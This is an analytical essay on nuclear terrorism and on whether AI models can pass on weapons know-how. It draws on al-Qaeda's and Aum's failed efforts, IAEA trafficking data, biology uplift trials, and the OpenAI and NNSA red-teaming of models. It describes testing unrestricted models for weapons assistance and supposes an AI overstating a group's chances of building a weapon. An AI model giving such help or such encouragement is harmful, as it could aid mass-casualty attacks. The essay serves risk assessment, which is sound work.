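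After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, soldiers and journalists found papers on nuclear weapons in houses and camps that al-Qaeda had used. The physicist David Albright, who studied many of them, concluded that the designs would not have worked and found no evidence that the group had gone beyond theory. CNN, which had commissioned Albright and two other experts to review the papers it had found, nevertheless reported a "serious weapons program". The papers are good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon, but they contain little sign of progress towards one.

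Al-Qaeda's leaders also claimed to already have nuclear weapons. Bin Laden said this to a Pakistani journalist in November 2001, and his deputy later spoke of buying "suitcase bombs" in Central Asia. Newspapers in several countries printed similar stories, one of which gave a figure of 48 weapons. RAND found no firm evidence that anyone completed such a sale, and there has been no nuclear attack in the quarter century since.

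The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence, reviewed the secret evidence in 2005. Its *Case Study* reports that in May 2002 government experts still had no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained fissile material or a weapon. Analysts had also judged before the war in Afghanistan that bin Laden had no nuclear device, but the commission criticised them for doing so without hard data or a detailed technical assessment of what his organisation could do. Confidence today that al-Qaeda had no fissile material or weapon therefore rests mostly on what searchers failed to find after the invasion and on the years since without a nuclear attack.

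### Did outside pressure stop al-Qaeda?

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a working nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed the group's Afghan sanctuary and won Pakistan's help. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's search for al-Qaeda's unconventional weapons, also considers disruption a likely explanation for the group's failure.

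The Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* disputes the claim that al-Qaeda was too disrupted to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since it carried out devastating conventional attacks in about ten countries during the same period. This is a fair point about chemical weapons but a weaker one about nuclear weapons, because a group can plan a bombing from a rented flat, whereas losing a secure base would badly harm a nuclear weapons project.

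Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort had begun by 1993 but achieved much less than its biological weapons programme. The WMD Commission found that the biological programme was extensive and well organised, used several sites in Afghanistan, and had been running for only two years before September 2001. Both had the same leaders, funds and sanctuary, so the difference must come largely from the nuclear task itself. Similarly, Aum produced sarin but never came close to a nuclear weapon.

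The invasion ended al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan, but by then the group had spent eight years without obtaining usable material. Lack of material was therefore probably the main obstacle here too. Fraudulent sellers made this worse by taking the group's time and money, and they succeeded partly because the buyers knew so little. Poor organisation may also have contributed, since a British defence official told RAND that al-Qaeda had too many projects running at once. The evidence is too thin to rank these causes with confidence. Harmouch may be right that a few more undisturbed years would have changed the outcome, but al-Qaeda would still have needed to find a seller with usable material, which it had failed to do in the previous eight years.

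### Nuclear material found outside control

The IAEA's database records 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen, smuggled or found where it should not be, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
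| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of these incidents have little to do with nuclear weapons. Only about 14 per cent involved nuclear material, a category that includes uranium that would need a great deal of further processing before it could be used in a weapon. Many of the others involved radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which could be used in dirty bombs. Among the trafficking cases up to 2019, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

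Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon have involved a few grams. A handful involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reports that, in data to the end of 2023, about 86 per cent of the trafficking cases were for profit, fewer than 2 per cent involved malicious use, and the rest were scams. The IAEA considers most traffickers opportunists who plan badly and lack technical skill, though a few recent cases looked better organised.

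The number of incidents reported in a single year is a poor guide to how many happened that year. States reported 236 in 2025 and 147 in 2024, but the increase came from governments reporting older incidents late, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Reporting is also voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

A more basic limitation is that the database records only incidents that somebody noticed. We would expect a long run of small seizures if very little fissile material had ever gone missing, but also if police caught the amateurs while a few competent thieves escaped. The IAEA says that nobody knows how many sales have succeeded. The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda make the first explanation more likely, because both were rich, determined buyers who spent years looking without finding a genuine seller.

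This record may not be a good guide to the future. RAND concluded in 2005 that Russian officials had been less corrupt, and Russian nuclear material more secure, than many Western analysts had claimed. The *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) describes a "dramatic deterioration" in security conditions in Russia and the United States, which hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. The index is published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that rates how well countries protect such material. It measures laws, institutions and practices, so a lower score means weaker protection, not that material has been stolen.

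### Could a group succeed if it had the material?

No group has had the material, so assessments of what one could do with it depend on expert judgement. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier (2006) call a nuclear attack one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. But they conclude that a highly capable group with a stolen weapon or enough material might succeed, and that there are few grounds for confidence that it would fail. Like most experts, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, does not think such a group could make the material itself. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that more than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's work and money had gone into producing the material (openparliament.ca).

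The best-known technical judgement on the question is the guarded 1987 analysis that Theodore Taylor co-wrote with its lead author, Carson Mark, another former Los Alamos designer. According to RAND's summary, it concluded that even the smallest team would need specialists from four different professions. Such a team could be small, which supports Bunn and Wier, but its members would need the right expertise. Aum could not assemble such a team from 300 scientists, and al-Qaeda, as far as anyone knows, only had contact with a few outside experts.

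Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, calls the likelihood of a terrorist nuclear attack "vanishingly small". A group would have to obtain the material, recruit specialists and keep the whole project secret for a long time. Mueller treats these as independent barriers, drawing on Michael Levi, an American analyst of nuclear terrorism. According to Kwok's summary of the argument, in a paper held by the University of Ottawa, a plot involves 20 steps, and failure at any one of them ends it.

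The strength of this argument depends on the odds of success at each step. A group with an even chance at each of 20 independent steps would complete them all about once in a million attempts, while a group with a nine-in-ten chance at each would succeed about once in eight. Nobody has good data for estimating these odds, so the number of steps alone proves little. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, just as skill and organisation were not independent in the worked example.

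The simple multiplication also leaves out a group's ability to try again after a technical failure. A group usually cannot try again after an arrest, so the risk of discovery, which Levi also stresses, is the stronger part of the case. If each of the 20 steps carried an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the group, the authorities would catch it about 64 per cent of the time, so defences can be useful without being close to perfect.

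Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. Bunn and Wier mainly ask what a group could do once it had the material, while Mueller asks how likely a group is to get the material and then do everything else. A reader can accept both answers. But the two sides also disagree about the steps after acquiring the material. Mueller thinks recruitment and secrecy are serious barriers, while Bunn and Wier are unwilling to rely on them.

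Al-Qaeda's case does not settle this remaining disagreement. American intelligence judged that the group could build at least a crude device if it obtained fissile material, which is consistent with Bunn and Wier's view. But the designs found in Kabul would not have worked. Having the material might have helped al-Qaeda recruit more capable people, or the group might have remained incompetent.

Forecasts of nuclear terrorism have a poor record. According to The American Conservative, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city within ten years, by terrorism or other means, at 87 per cent. Neither happened. Garwin's estimate left a 13 per cent chance of no explosion, while Mueller's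 view made that outcome almost certain. Ten years without an explosion should therefore multiply the odds of Mueller's view against Garwin's by about eight. This is much weaker evidence about Bunn and Wier's claim, because that claim concerns a group that already has the material.

Specialists remained divided over the threat of nuclear terrorism. In *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that it was growing, and the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins took the opposing view.

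### Why most groups choose conventional weapons

Intelligence agencies in the 1970s and 1980s already thought that terrorists might be able to build a crude nuclear bomb if they had the material, but doubted that they would want one. Mass killing would not have helped most groups politically. Aum and al-Qaeda showed that some groups want to kill very large numbers of people, but neither killed anyone with a nuclear weapon.

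In practice, guns and explosives are cheaper and more reliable than unconventional weapons. Stratfor draws this lesson from Aum's years of expensive work on such weapons, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities* likewise says that all but the most sophisticated terrorists will probably find conventional weapons more viable. A nuclear project would tie up a group's best people and its money for years, with a high risk of arrest and no usable weapon until the end.

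Mowatt-Larssen argues, in a report covered by the Deccan Herald, that al-Qaeda could easily have mounted small attacks with unconventional weapons but held back because it wanted something larger. This explanation is hard to test because a group holding out for a better weapon behaves much like a group that has failed to get one.

Most groups would probably still choose conventional weapons if advice were easier to get. Their reasons include cost, delay and the shortage of nuclear material, which advice does little to change. Good advice might even discourage them from pursuing nuclear weapons. When bin Laden consulted a man with decades of nuclear experience, he reportedly learned that his material was useless. Advice would also make the alternatives easier to develop. Asahara chose chemical weapons because his chemical programme was ahead, and an adviser who helped with both chemical and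 nuclear weapons might have left it ahead.

The risk rises even if groups only believe that building a nuclear weapon has become easy. An AI system that overstated a group's chances could persuade it to try. Most such attempts would fail, but with more groups trying to buy fissile material, someone with access to it might be tempted to steal some. That would weaken the barrier that has mattered most, the difficulty of obtaining the material.

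Advice could matter most to the rare group that wants a nuclear weapon for its own sake and has the money to keep trying. Aum was such a group, and its leaders turned away from building a weapon partly because it looked too difficult. A better adviser might have persuaded them to keep trying for longer, but they had little time because Asahara had predicted Armageddon for 1995, and the cult still had no fissile material.

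## Can AI pass on tacit knowledge?

A better adviser could have helped Aum only by supplying something its 300 scientists and their library lacked. If they lacked skill, the adviser would have needed a way to pass it on. Whether a language model can do this depends on which of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge is missing, because each is unwritten for a different reason.

### What experts never bothered to write down

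Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest kind for a model to pass on, since it goes unwritten only because people keep it secret or don't think to record it. Often somebody has written it down, in a forum post or an old thesis that a beginner would never find. A model trained on these sources can supply it when the beginner asks.

A model may also help with what Collins calls mismatched saliences. The friend who was never told that the cook's oven runs hot gets an underdone cake and has no reason to suspect the oven. A model trained on thousands of complaints about underdone cakes might well suggest the oven as the cause, even though the cook never told anyone about it.

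Models can also work from records of what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used language models to put the tacit knowledge of expert tutors into words. The researchers then gave novice tutors different versions of the resulting guidelines, and each novice replied to five conversations that ended in a student's mistake. The study concluded that the models explained the experts' knowledge better than the experts did. But tutoring by text is a favourable case, because the transcript contains nearly everything the expert did. No such transcript exists for a machinist's work, and any record of a weapon designer's reviews would be in a classified archive.

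A model cannot pass on a fact that is missing from its sources and that it cannot work out. When NNSA tried to make Fogbank again, the old records were incomplete, so a model trained on them would have had the same gaps. It might have flagged the gaps earlier, but someone would still have had to run the process to find out what was missing.

### Bodily skill and the equipment that replaces it

Polanyi thought that a pupil has to find the knack of a physical skill by his own effort. A coach can help him find it sooner by telling him what he is doing wrong. Language models can do a little of this, since a user can send them a photograph of the work and ask what went wrong, but the user still has to practise.

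Manufacturers can sometimes remove the need for a skill by building it into a machine. Dennis describes how Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Today a company can buy a far more sophisticated particle accelerator to make computer chips, and its staff don't need to have studied with the inventor. Manufacturers have also built the skill needed for the polymerase chain reaction into machines.

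Dennis does not say why this happened to these two techniques, but the steps are fairly clear. Skilled people must first learn which of their habits matter, which takes many repetitions in many laboratories. Engineers then design a machine that reproduces those habits the same way every time. The manufacturer has to sell enough machines to recover the cost, and it corrects the faults that customers report in the next version. This depends on many buyers who want the same thing and can talk about it openly.

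Weapons work has no such market, because the few states that do it keep it secret. The Khan network came closest to selling a standard package, but Libya could not use what it bought. Skills used only for weapons will therefore probably remain tacit. However, a weapons programme also needs many skills that civilian industry uses and continues to standardise for its own reasons. Kemp describes this process when he says that ordinary industry overtook the best tools of the 1950s.

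Allison and Herzog argue that general language models can become more knowledgeable about the sciences relevant to a nuclear product even if nobody wants that product. A specialised AI tool appears only if some industry wants it, but developers want language models to be good at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because those abilities sell. This is a good argument against expecting the lack of a market to hold back AI advice, but it applies less to equipment, which somebody still has to design, make and sell.

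### The norms of a working community

Collins thought that people could acquire collective tacit knowledge only by taking part in a community, and language was one of his main examples. Language models now write fluently without having belonged to any society. Text evidently carries more of a community's norms than we would expect from his account, at least when the community writes a lot in public.

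Weapon designers taught one another in classified reviews, and outsiders have only what some of them later told sociologists. Collins and Thorne identified the broader problem that models have no access to the spoken exchanges of closed expert groups, and weapon design is an extreme case. A model may well have absorbed the general habits of physicists and engineers, but it has had little chance to learn how far a designer may depart from a drawing, or whose opinion to trust when two designers disagree.

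A test in biology gives some idea of how models handle this sort of judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that preceded each of 20 real laboratory decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. They marked the answers against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, and the weakest met 18 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

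A one-sentence hint often helped, which Reilly and colleagues take as evidence that the models already had the necessary knowledge. If so, they lacked a sense of which facts mattered at that moment, which is close to what the weapon designers called judgment. The scores are only a rough guide, because they measure agreement with one laboratory's choices, and another good laboratory might have chosen differently.

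### Reasons to expect erosion

A language model will answer the same question ten times, at whatever level the learner needs, which few experts have time to do. Beginners also need not be embarrassed to ask it.

A general AI model also combines knowledge from many fields, which no single recruit to a weapons programme could do. It has been trained on published work in every field, so a specialist in one can at least use it to learn what questions to ask in another. But its breadth is greatest in explicit knowledge, and people who have only read about a skill often misjudge how hard it is.

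Help in interpreting failure may matter most, because people acquire much of their tacit knowledge by working out what went wrong. A model that could explain a failed attempt would shorten the trial and error that Dennis says slows programmes down. Developers are now testing this ability in biology. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which agents have to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI built them because earlier tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

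Models in 2026 produce new results in mathematics and cryptography, so it is no longer reasonable to claim, as some sceptics do, that a model can only repeat what is in its training data. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that methods that generate and score many candidate solutions have improved known bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Reilly and colleagues found that deciding what to do next in ordinary laboratory research remains much harder for models.

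### Reasons to expect the barrier to hold

AI's ability in mathematics may not carry over to work with materials, where answers are harder to check. Zitnik explains that an AI system working on mathematics can often have each candidate solution checked immediately, at negligible cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

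Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the same difficulty. Explosive tests are rare and conspicuous, and fissile material is too scarce to waste on practice. There would therefore be few chances to correct a model's bad advice or its user's mistakes.

The data that would improve the advice are also missing. Bajema and Zarka point out that a machine-learning model is only as good as its training data, and that relevant data on weapons of mass destruction are often scarce, classified or inaccessible. American designers had to adjust their computer codes to match the results of past nuclear tests before they would trust the codes. A newcomer has no such results, and a model cannot work out by reasoning alone what hundreds of explosions would have shown.

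This argument from missing data is strongest for advanced arsenals. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design without secret data, though they needed people with test experience to confirm it. A state that already has weapons could also train a model on its own archives, so missing data is a much smaller obstacle for existing nuclear powers than for newcomers.

Bajema and Zarka's other main objection is that publicly available models sometimes give plausible but wrong answers, and users need expertise to spot them. Al-Qaeda's buyers fell for worthless material because none of them was a physicist, and people like them would be poorly placed to judge a chatbot's answers. They could ask the model to check its answer, but it may well repeat the mistake.

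That problem should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. A beginner can safely follow an adviser who is nearly always right, just as most drivers follow satellite navigation without being able to read a map. The objection therefore depends on how reliable models are on the subject, which is hard to measure where training data are thin.

### Can states absorb it?

Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on proliferation, more because of its users than because of the technology. In his view, a state needs "absorption capacity" to adopt an invention, meaning money, equipment, a mature organisation and the ability to focus and experiment. He reasons that if centrifuges slowed down the states that bought them from Khan, there is much less reason to expect a general technology such as AI to speed anyone up.

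Montgomery also expects other governments to react. He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for a system in which each change provokes responses that partly cancel it. Governments tightened export controls after they discovered Iraq's secret programme, and again after the Khan network. Most of what Montgomery writes about AI concerns detection. He thinks it may help governments find hidden activity, but notes that one attempt to do this with news articles missed known proliferation risks.

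Allison and Herzog reply that his cases involve hardware, which is hard to move and use, whereas commercial AI is already everywhere. They argue that most states probably have people who are good at using it, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. They add that AI automates the transfer of tacit knowledge, and that governments once put off by the difficulty of building a bomb may come to think it feasible.

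The reply is a good answer to part of Montgomery's argument. Khan's customers received plans without the designers' reasons for their choices, whereas anyone can ask a language model for reasons, though it sometimes gives bad ones. States will not have the trouble adopting AI that Libya had adopting centrifuges.

But the drone comparison assumes that skill with AI carries over to nuclear work. Ukraine's racers already had the skill that the army needed, whereas people who use AI to write software or reports have not learned to run a nuclear plant. Libya's broken telephones and absent scientists were problems of a later stage, when a state has to make a technology work inside a real organisation. Allison and Herzog say little about that stage. Their claim that AI automates the transfer of tacit knowledge would change this assessment if it were true, and researchers have begun to test it on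 beginners in biology laboratories.

### Trials with novices

Language models help beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

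Hands-on work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. It randomly assigned them to use the internet either with language models blocked or with access to the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

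Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were ordinary laboratory work that together modelled a longer virology procedure. Staff told participants what to achieve but gave them no technical instruction. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. The table also shows how many the researchers and a panel of forecasters had expected to do so.

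| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of showing it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly lowered the chance of success or considerably raised it, but they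 probably did not triple it.

There were signs that the models helped along the way. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Yet its members came to see the models as less useful over the weeks, while the other group increasingly believed that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, as one would expect if some of the skill is easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task than people who used them less.

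Later work suggests that tacit knowledge may not fully explain why the models didn't help novices. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. One task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used components and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

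Bad advice had therefore stopped many people before their manual skill was tested. If all 60 had made the right choice and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with, and even then most of the group would have failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect.

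The cell-growing result also suggests that people can learn some laboratory skills without being taught in person. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The author adds that such trials may underestimate what models can do, because participants may be slow to learn to use them. In this trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work.

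### What carries over to nuclear work

No comparable trial exists for nuclear weapons, and nobody could run one responsibly, so the biology results are only indirect evidence. The gap between answering questions and doing the work should also exist in nuclear programmes, because they too need people who can get real equipment to work. High scores on written questions would then be a poor guide to what a group could build. The difficulty beginners have in recognising bad advice should also apply, and it may be worse than in biology because fewer people have published corrections.

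The trial's specific numbers do not carry over to nuclear weapons. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory, a stock of materials, unlimited attempts and a clear definition of success. A non-state group seeking a nuclear weapon would have none of these. The trial also left out acquiring materials, which has been the most important obstacle in the nuclear case. It therefore probably makes a model's help look more useful than it would be to such a group.

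Other differences suggest the opposite. The participants were individual beginners with part-time access for eight weeks, while a determined group might work for years and include people with relevant training. The models were also more than a year older than today's. Since some failures came from errors that newer models no longer make, the trial cannot show how much of the barrier will remain.

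The novice trial shows even less about states. A government would give the model to engineers who could notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues mention separate demonstrations in which AI has sped up trained researchers' work. The METR author expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run than the novice trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in a known procedure.

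## What has testing of AI models on nuclear questions shown?

Instead of running a hands-on trial, developers and the US government have asked models nuclear questions and judged their answers. The fullest public account of such a test is two years old. It is in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests) for o1, a language model from December 2024 that reasons at length before answering.

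### The o1 evaluation

OpenAI (2024) relied mainly on red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful help from a model. The company found nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects, with varied experience in government and industry. It taught them its four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz. The specialists then talked freely with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to see the worst case.

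The specialists held 42 conversations and assessed whether the model could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. They rated four conversations as high risk, but OpenAI sent these to more experts, who lowered all four ratings. The final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium. The version with refusal training refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating. OpenAI rated that version low risk overall and concluded that it "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons".

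The low rating depends partly on those refusals. Without them, the specialists saw a medium risk in about a quarter of the conversations. OpenAI does not explain what "medium" meant for nuclear weapons, but o1 reached that level in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. If the nuclear level was similar, the ten conversations suggest that trained people could have got some help from the unrestricted model, but not that a novice could have built anything with it.

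Forty-two conversations is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample, finding none that deserved a high rating would be compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. The sample was not random, since specialists probably chose better questions than most users would. But a determined programme could keep asking for months. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on the risk, because more skilful prompting, further training or longer use might reveal abilities its testers missed.

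The ratings do not measure uplift either, because the specialists compared the model's answers with written definitions of risk, and OpenAI reported no comparison group working with a library or a search engine. OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift in biology, where six experts used o1 for a week to answer long questions about biological threats. All six said o1 sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly by giving them information they would not have found online, although it sometimes got details wrong.

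Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote two further tests for OpenAI, both multiple-choice. The first had 222 questions on general nuclear engineering, and the released o1 did 20 per cent better on it than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The second had 87 questions that called for expert and tacit knowledge, links between fields, and calculation. The released o1 scored 70 per cent on it.

That score is hard to judge because OpenAI gave no human score on the same questions. On a comparable set of biology questions, o1 beat the median expert's score of 57 per cent, but did not beat the 80 per cent that experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. The nuclear set is also small enough that chance alone could have moved the result by about ten points either way. Guessing also raises scores. If every question had four possible answers, a model that knew the answers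 to 60 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would be expected to score 70 per cent.

The answer to a test question about tacit knowledge becomes explicit once someone writes it down. In the biology entries of its system cards, OpenAI describes such questions as ones a person could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors, knowing people in the field, or having tried the procedure. Most of that is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. A written test cannot measure bodily skill, and it can measure a community's shared judgement only where its members agree on an answer.

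All three tests also combined nuclear weapons with radiological ones, and OpenAI did not publish separate results. Some or all of the ten medium ratings may therefore concern dirty bombs, not nuclear weapons.

### What an unclassified test can establish

OpenAI used no classified information, and it acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories.

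A test of this kind can show how well a model knows the published literature, how clearly it explains that literature, and whether it can connect different fields. This matters because the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed only published sources to reach a credible design. But testers cannot grade an answer about secret information unless they know that information. They could mistake a confident error for a correct deduction, or the reverse, so the test might overstate or miss the danger of an answer.

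Anyone judging o1's answers on open evidence was in the same position as the Nth Country physicists before Livermore's experts gave their verdict.

### OpenAI's change of category

In April 2025, four months after the o1 card, OpenAI changed its rules for deciding which dangers to test for. The old rules grouped nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI measures these abilities whenever it releases a model covered by the framework, and it must have adequate model safeguards (measures to stop an AI giving dangerous help) before it releases a model that crosses a set threshold. Nuclear and radiological risk became a "research" category, which has no threshold.

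OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI does not say which of them nuclear risk fails, so the last column below is inference.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does nuclear risk meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Disputed, since advice supplies no fissile material |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful without classified information |
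| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome the same people could not have achieved, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since states built weapons without AI but no non-state group has |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can no longer prevent | Yes |

OpenAI most likely moved nuclear risk to its research categories because it could not yet test for it properly. Those categories cover risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously and abilities that could weaken its other protections, and nuclear weapons do not belong in the second group. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". If so, the move does not mean that OpenAI found the risk to be low.

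OpenAI may also have thought the risk was low. In the o1 card, it said it concentrated on chemical and biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both got further with chemical or biological weapons than with nuclear ones, which is consistent with that ranking.

OpenAI's framework defines the nuclear danger as an ability to enable, or significantly accelerate, the development of a nuclear threat or access to one "while remaining undetected". The requirement to remain undetected would seem to exclude a state that expelled its inspectors and used AI to build a weapon openly, although that would still be a serious case of proliferation. OpenAI says it would strengthen its model safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model reached this ability. Until then, it has promised to study the threat, develop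 better tests, and publish summaries where feasible.

The arrangement still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, refers readers to the April 2025 framework. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that week, rates the model as critical for cyberattacks, high for biological and chemical weapons, and below high for AI research. The card's chapter on severe risks contains nothing about nuclear weapons. The November card for GPT-6.2 uses the same three tracked categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

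The GPT-6 Astra chapter gives no results for nuclear questions. OpenAI may have tested the model on them and kept the results private, or it may not have tested it, so the omission is not evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. The public cannot use o1's score of 70 per cent to estimate what current models know, because o1 is much weaker than the models now on sale.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

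The National Nuclear Security Administration, which has staff who know classified nuclear information, has been red teaming Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported late that year that the agency had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was working on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that was due to last until February 2025.

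Anthropic says it entered the partnership because nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate these risks alone. Its employees could not write questions about secrets or grade the answers. Sharing a grade would also reveal a secret if it confirmed that the model's answer was correct. Livermore's managers guarded against the same kind of leak during the Nth Country Experiment.

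Anthropic therefore brought the model to the testers by installing Claude in a top secret computing environment, with help from its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had run in such an environment before. President Biden made such testing official policy in October 2024 with a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

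Very little about the results is public. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Marina Favaro, who runs the company's national security policy, later told WIRED that the NNSA had since tested successive Claude models and was giving the company feedback. Her remarks, reproduced in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, describe how the testing works but include no score or risk rating.

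The NNSA and Anthropic have also built a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear subjects. They might have built it because the tests showed something alarming, or as a precaution whatever the results.

Secrecy justifies withholding the questions and answers, but it's a weaker reason for withholding an overall rating, since OpenAI published one for o1 without revealing anything about weapons. The NNSA may have other reasons, such as not wanting to advertise a model that did well. Whatever the reason, outsiders have to take the tests on trust, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the results look. Axios noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and Anthropic had just made Claude available to American intelligence agencies.

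### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Anthropic's precautions achieve much. According to the institute's summary of her comments to WIRED, she regards the company's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to protect them is pointless.

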